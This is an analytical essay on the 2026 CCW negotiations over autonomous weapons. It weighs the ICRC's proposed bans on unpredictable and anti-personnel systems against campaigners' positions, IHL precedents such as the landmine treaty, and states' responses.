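The change from "understand" to "can understand" affects what the user must know. The chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that it was possible (United Nations transcript). A manufacturer could meet this requirement by supplying a good manual, even if the commander never read it. The removal of "design and development" also matters, because the ICRC wants to ban some weapons for their design, before anyone uses them.

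The new word order in the phrase on control attaches "human" only to "judgement". A representative of Nottingham University had objected to this when it appeared in the revised draft, and Human Rights Watch had asked states to link the word to both nouns. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the adopted text as affirming that compliance requires human control. Türkiye reads it much more narrowly. According to the United Nations transcript, it said on 4 September that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not demand constant, direct human control at every phase of use. The ICRC does not demand such constant control either, but it wants the treaty to add to existing law.

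The adopted report kept some of the detail. The chair told the preparatory committee that it specifies how people exercise control and judgement and lists measures for doing so (United Nations transcript). Türkiye's statement shows that a provision on mission parameters was still in the text hours before adoption. It is less certain whether paragraph 32's ban on effects that people cannot anticipate survived. Türkiye mentioned a paragraph 32, but an earlier deletion had changed many of the numbers by then, so it may have meant a different paragraph. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions the ban.

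Utrecht University's representative had suggested that the delegates replace the disputed terms but keep the substance. The representative conceded that uncertainty about the terms was a valid concern, but argued that the rules on precautions and proportionality already presuppose predictability, since both require an attacker to foresee effects. The text could therefore refer to "anticipated effects" instead of using the word "predictable". On traceability, the representative proposed requiring states to keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct what a weapon did, a requirement that a court could apply more easily than the word "traceable".

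### Vague words in existing law

IHL already uses terms as open as these. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a ratio of deaths to military advantage. In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. A court could judge "sufficiently" predictable effects in much the same way. The ICRC's proposed ban on use suits this approach because its test is whether the user can be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. In the invented example, the commander who expects five false matches would fail that test, but lawyers would disagree about the commander who expects 0.3.

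The CCW offers a model for defining such words without numbers. Its protocol on incendiary weapons defines "feasible" precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Nottingham University proposed something similar for the terms in paragraph 39(c), defining predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Reviewers would still have to judge what counts as "reliably", but they would know what to test and under which conditions.

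The comparison with "excessive" also has limits. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive, which suggests that states did not consider "excessive" precise enough on its own to justify prison sentences.

More importantly, "excessive" governs particular attacks, while the ICRC also wants "unpredictable" to govern which weapons a state may build. A commander can weigh the facts of one attack on the day, but a defence ministry has to know years ahead whether the weapon it is paying for will be lawful, and rival states have to be able to tell whether it has complied. The vagueness objection is therefore much stronger against the ban on unpredictable designs than against the ban on unpredictable use. A narrower design rule, such as a ban on weapons that change their own targeting criteria after launch, would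 give ministries something definite to check.

Deleting the disputed words in September did not remove the need for these judgements. An armed force that buys the munition in the example still has to decide what false-match rate it will accept, over what area and for how long. Few forces are likely to publish the figures they choose.

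## Whether the proposed bans cover too little or too much

Most campaigners for a treaty agree with the ICRC about what the main contents of the treaty should be. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the British disarmament group Article 36 welcomed the ICRC's 2021 position within about a week, mainly because it combined bans with regulation, as Article 36's own proposals did. Two months later, Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) also called for a ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which runs Reaching Critical Will, belong to the Stop Killer Robots coalition. Where the campaigners want more than the ICRC does, they address their demands to states.

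The main difference is that Stop Killer Robots would also ban every autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control. The two positions give these results for four examples:

| Weapon | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers while an operator watches | Banned | Banned |
| Anti-tank drone that keeps learning after launch, so nobody can predict what it will hit | Banned | Banned |
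| Predictable anti-tank drone that nobody can recall | Allowed within limits, if it can destroy or disable itself | Banned if people cannot meaningfully control it |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits |

### Weapons that nobody can recall

The ICRC would let an army keep the drone in the third row and use it, for example, for half an hour over an empty battlefield, while the campaign's rule might require the army to give it up. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that a delegation at an online consultation in January 2026 asked for a ban on systems without meaningful human control. That request concerned the GGE's draft. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also criticised the draft, saying that the focus on legal compliance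 risked playing down the wider importance of human control.

The ICRC loses little by leaving this ban out, provided that states accept its limits on time, area and supervision. If states adopted the two bans without those limits, they would leave a large gap, because a predictable weapon could search for and attack tanks across a whole province for a month.

### Tanks with people inside

Neither the ICRC nor Stop Killer Robots would ban all autonomous weapons that attack vehicles. The campaign's reason is that these weapons' target profiles represent vehicles, not people. But a tank usually has a crew of three or four, and if software selects the tank, they die without anyone having considered them individually.

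In *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm argued that many objections to targeting people apply equally to weapons aimed at objects, although some uses of those weapons might be justifiable. She was criticizing a German army paper that proposed to ban only certain lethal anti-personnel systems. She wrote before the ICRC took its position, and quoted its observation that weapons aimed at objects can kill people inside those objects.

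The objection still applies to the ICRC's position, because its ethical argument concerns human deliberation before a killing, whatever the sensor detects. The legal difficulty also remains, because a drone that recognises the shape of a tank may not register that the crew are standing beside it with their hands up. Limits on duration and a supervising operator make it less likely that the drone would kill them, but do not rule it out. A rule that allowed only targets without crews, such as missiles, would be more consistent, but it would outlaw many anti-tank weapons that armed forces already own, so far fewer states would accept it.

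### Police use and targeting software

The ICRC's March 2026 paper does not cover policing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) does, and it examines how autonomous weapons would affect human rights in both peace and war. The report criticises the weapons but does not criticise the ICRC, which cites it.

The gap in coverage of policing is smaller than it looks, because the ICRC's draft ban on anti-personnel systems would apply "in all circumstances". The CCW normally covers only armed conflict, but a 2001 amendment allows new protocols to set their own scope. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also used policing as an argument for the ban. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at whoever matches a profile could hardly meet that standard.

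Software that recommends targets to a human commander is a more serious omission. Stop Killer Robots cited reports linking military AI in general to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza, but it did not criticise the ICRC for excluding such software or ask states to add it to the treaty. In one of those reports, the magazine *+972* wrote in 2024 that Israeli officers took about 20 seconds to approve a person the Lavender program had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the account.

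If the account is right, the ICRC's definition would not cover Lavender, because a person formally chose each target. An armed force could avoid the ban on targeting people by adding an approval step that takes a few seconds. Extending the treaty to all such software would be difficult, because it would then have to cover maps, databases and much else that helps commanders avoid civilians. A minimum standard for what the approving officer must check would address the problem more directly. Leaving these tools out of the treaty is reasonable only if states adopt separate rules for them.

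León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, is more concerned with what happens after human control has failed. According to the institute's summary of his op-ed (2026), the proposals before states do not close the enforcement gap that then arises. He is criticising the states' text, but the ICRC's March paper also sets accountability aside, and none of its three recommendations covers who would be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

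### Soldiers as lawful targets

Other critics think a ban on using autonomous weapons against people forbids too much. Under international humanitarian law, an enemy soldier is a lawful target even when asleep or retreating, unless they have surrendered, been captured or been incapacitated by wounds or sickness. The ban would therefore outlaw some attacks that would be legal if a person aimed the weapon.

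Marco Sassòli, a Geneva law professor who had worked for the ICRC, took a view close to Ronald Arkin's in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014). He argued that a robot can hold its fire until the target has proved legitimate, though he treated the technical questions as open. Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, opposed a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), partly because it could rule out weapons that reduce harm. None of them was responding to the ICRC's proposal, which came in 2021.

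The argument that the bans cover too much is strongest where no civilians remain. For example, a drone might spend ten minutes searching two square kilometres of trenches for people with rifles, on a front that civilians left two years ago. Parts of eastern Ukraine come close to this. The legal case against such a drone would depend almost entirely on the risk to soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

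### Recognising surrender

The ICRC points out that there is no single legally agreed sign of surrender. Belgium and France, among others, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help.

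Critics can reply that artillery is lawful even though a shell cannot recognise surrender either. The 1977 protocol protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or should in the circumstances recognise, as out of the fight. Gunners who fire at an occupied trench several kilometres away usually cannot know that someone in it has just surrendered. An autonomous drone's camera, however, detects the individual before the drone strikes, and it would be odd if an army could avoid the duty to spare that person by arranging for nobody to view the image.

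The ICRC adds that using such drones in swarms could breach the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors), because drones that cannot recognise the wounded would keep striking them. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a similar result from an attack near Bakhmut in about 2024: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him and reports that ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants in the attack.

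In support, the ICRC quotes the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, who wrote that using these weapons "without appropriate capabilities" to identify and spare such people would violate the rule on quarter. A weapon that could identify and spare them would therefore meet his condition. The ICRC assumes that no machine will manage this, which was a safer assumption about sensors that registered only heat and shape than it is about current AI models, which can interpret video. Public evidence of how well these models would perform at night, in smoke or against soldiers who feign surrender is still lacking.

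Armies could also make recognition easier by agreeing on a signal, although an unconscious soldier could not give it. Ukraine published instructions in 2022 on how Russian soldiers could surrender to a drone, and some did, although a human pilot was watching. Brehm anticipated this kind of solution and argued that it would leave people in the weapon's path having to show that they were not targets, when the attacker should have to show that they were.

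The legal argument therefore supports a ban only for as long as machines cannot reliably spare people who are wounded or surrendering.

### Dignity, bias and proliferation

The ICRC needs its ethical argument, that killing by a machine process offends human dignity, to justify a permanent ban. Brehm gives the fullest version of this argument. Like the ICRC, she objects that nobody can choose to spare a lawful target once the weapon is active. She thinks better sensors would not help, because the wrong lies in how people are killed rather than who is killed.

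Anderson and Waxman replied that arguments of this kind ultimately rest on a moral principle which people either accept or reject. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher went further in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), arguing that people under attack suffer no greater loss of dignity than if the threat came from a crewed bomber. This is a serious difficulty for the ICRC, since a soldier killed by a shell receives no individual consideration either. The ICRC can answer that the gunner at least chose the time and place of the strike. Whether this difference is enough is a moral judgement that accuracy tests cannot settle.

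Campaigners also object to algorithmic bias. *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' March statement to the GGE, argues that developers can reduce this bias but never remove it, and that errors would fall hardest on groups who already suffer discrimination. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit humanitarian worker, made a related point about poorer countries in *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a guest post on the ICRC's blog. The post argues that automated force will do most harm to the people least able to build or resist it. Both arguments depend on outcomes, so more accurate or more evenly distributed weapons would weaken them.

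The ICRC's worry about proliferation would remain even if the weapons worked perfectly, because an accurate weapon is more dangerous than a crude one if its owner wants to kill civilians. The ICRC warned in August that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or modify anti-personnel systems. A treaty would not stop an armed group from writing its own software for a commercial drone, but it could reduce the number of factory-made weapons available for theft or resale.

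### Whether the ban still matches practice

The ICRC describes its ban on targeting people as "grounded in present practice", since armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects, and says it would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed the weapons. Battlefield reports have begun to undermine this reasoning. In 2021, Article 36 pointed to a UN panel's account of fighting in Libya, in which drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces. The panel did not establish that a weapon had killed anyone while operating autonomously.

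The Bakhmut attack is a clearer case. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks it was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. He also reports that an autonomous weapon killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. His account conflicts with the AFP report of August 2026, which said experts had no confirmed case. His source for how the Bakhmut drones chose their targets is the drone maker, which has a commercial interest in the claim. Even so, states can no longer assume that armed forces use none of the weapons the ban would prohibit.

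### The landmine precedent

Anti-personnel mines matter to the argument because they are simple autonomous weapons aimed at people, and most states have banned them. States first tried to restrict them through a 1980 CCW protocol, which the parties tightened in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. Many governments still thought this inadequate, and in 1997 they adopted a separate treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

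This history supports the ICRC because states have already distinguished between weapons that people set off and weapons that vehicles set off, and because they adopted a ban after finding that rules on use did not protect civilians well enough. The ICRC also credits the 1997 treaty with vastly reducing the number of victims.

The reasons for banning mines apply only partly to drones. Mines stay in the ground and kill farmers and children years after a war, but a drone with a 40-minute battery can do so only if its warhead fails to explode. States banned mines after decades of documented civilian casualties, whereas the evidence about anti-personnel drones consists of a few contested incidents. The 1997 treaty also was not based on the view that soldiers have a right not to be killed by machines, so it lends little support to the argument from dignity.

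The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also be harder to enforce than the ban on anti-personnel mines. An inspector can often tell an anti-personnel mine from an anti-vehicle mine by its fuse, but a software change could let a drone that attacks tanks attack soldiers instead. That change would violate the ban, but other states might not detect it.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. States would probably be reluctant to give up anti-personnel drones for the same reason, especially if they expect to fight a larger army.

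### The two additions of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, the GGE's draft contained no ban on targeting people. It also no longer included a provision, present in the May and December 2025 versions, that restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. In its August working paper, the ICRC nevertheless called the draft a "strong and sufficient" basis for negotiations. It also warned that these two omissions significantly undermined the draft's effectiveness, and proposed wording to fix each.

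A new paragraph 35 bis would ban developing or using weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or that otherwise have a target profile representing people. This wording closely follows the definition in the 1997 mine treaty. A new item in paragraph 36 would limit the use of autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

The ICRC explained the limit on targets with the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers and then returns. Like a lorry in military use, the bus is a lawful target only temporarily, and a weapon launched while soldiers are aboard may hit it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

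The limit would be a military disadvantage because autonomous weapons could not attack the bus even when it was full of soldiers. An enemy might respond by moving more troops in civilian vehicles, which would put other civilian traffic at risk. But a person could still identify the bus and attack it with another weapon.

The two additions also support each other. Soldiers may ride to an attack on ordinary motorcycles, and a manufacturer could claim that its drone targets the motorcycle, not the rider. A ban on targeting people might not prohibit that drone, but the limit to military objectives by nature would, because an ordinary motorcycle is a civilian object.

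### How states answered, and whether the strategy was sound

The ICRC's additions made no visible progress at the GGE's last session. On 3 September the chair asked delegations not to list everything they wanted, and he mentioned neither addition when he summarized the changes in his revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, none of the first ten delegations to speak after him asked for them. Switzerland and Austria called the text a minimum basis, and Brazil called it a "landing zone". France and Portugal argued that delegations could be flexible because they were not writing a treaty. A state may have raised the additions that evening, when delegates discussed the paragraphs on human control in an informal meeting.

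The ICRC had good reasons to accept a weaker starting point. According to Stop Killer Robots, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. The campaign used the same strategy, supporting the text as a starting point and asking states to add a ban on anti-personnel systems during negotiations. If either had demanded the ban first, opponents would have had another reason to reject the whole text. The ICRC was also open about what it still wanted, and Larson reported its public call for both bans in the same month.

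The concession risked bringing nothing in return, and so far it has brought little. States weakened the text further in September, and in November the Review Conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. Governments that oppose the ban can now quote the ICRC's words "strong and sufficient" and leave out the rest of its paper. But a stricter position would probably not have achieved more, since Russia objected to negotiating at all.

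Stop Killer Robots pointed to another route within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The 66 parties that support the text would be just enough. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so Russia could still block the result.

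The argument for the ban continued on the ICRC's own blog after the conference. The 3 December post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) describes an "urgent need to revisit" a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
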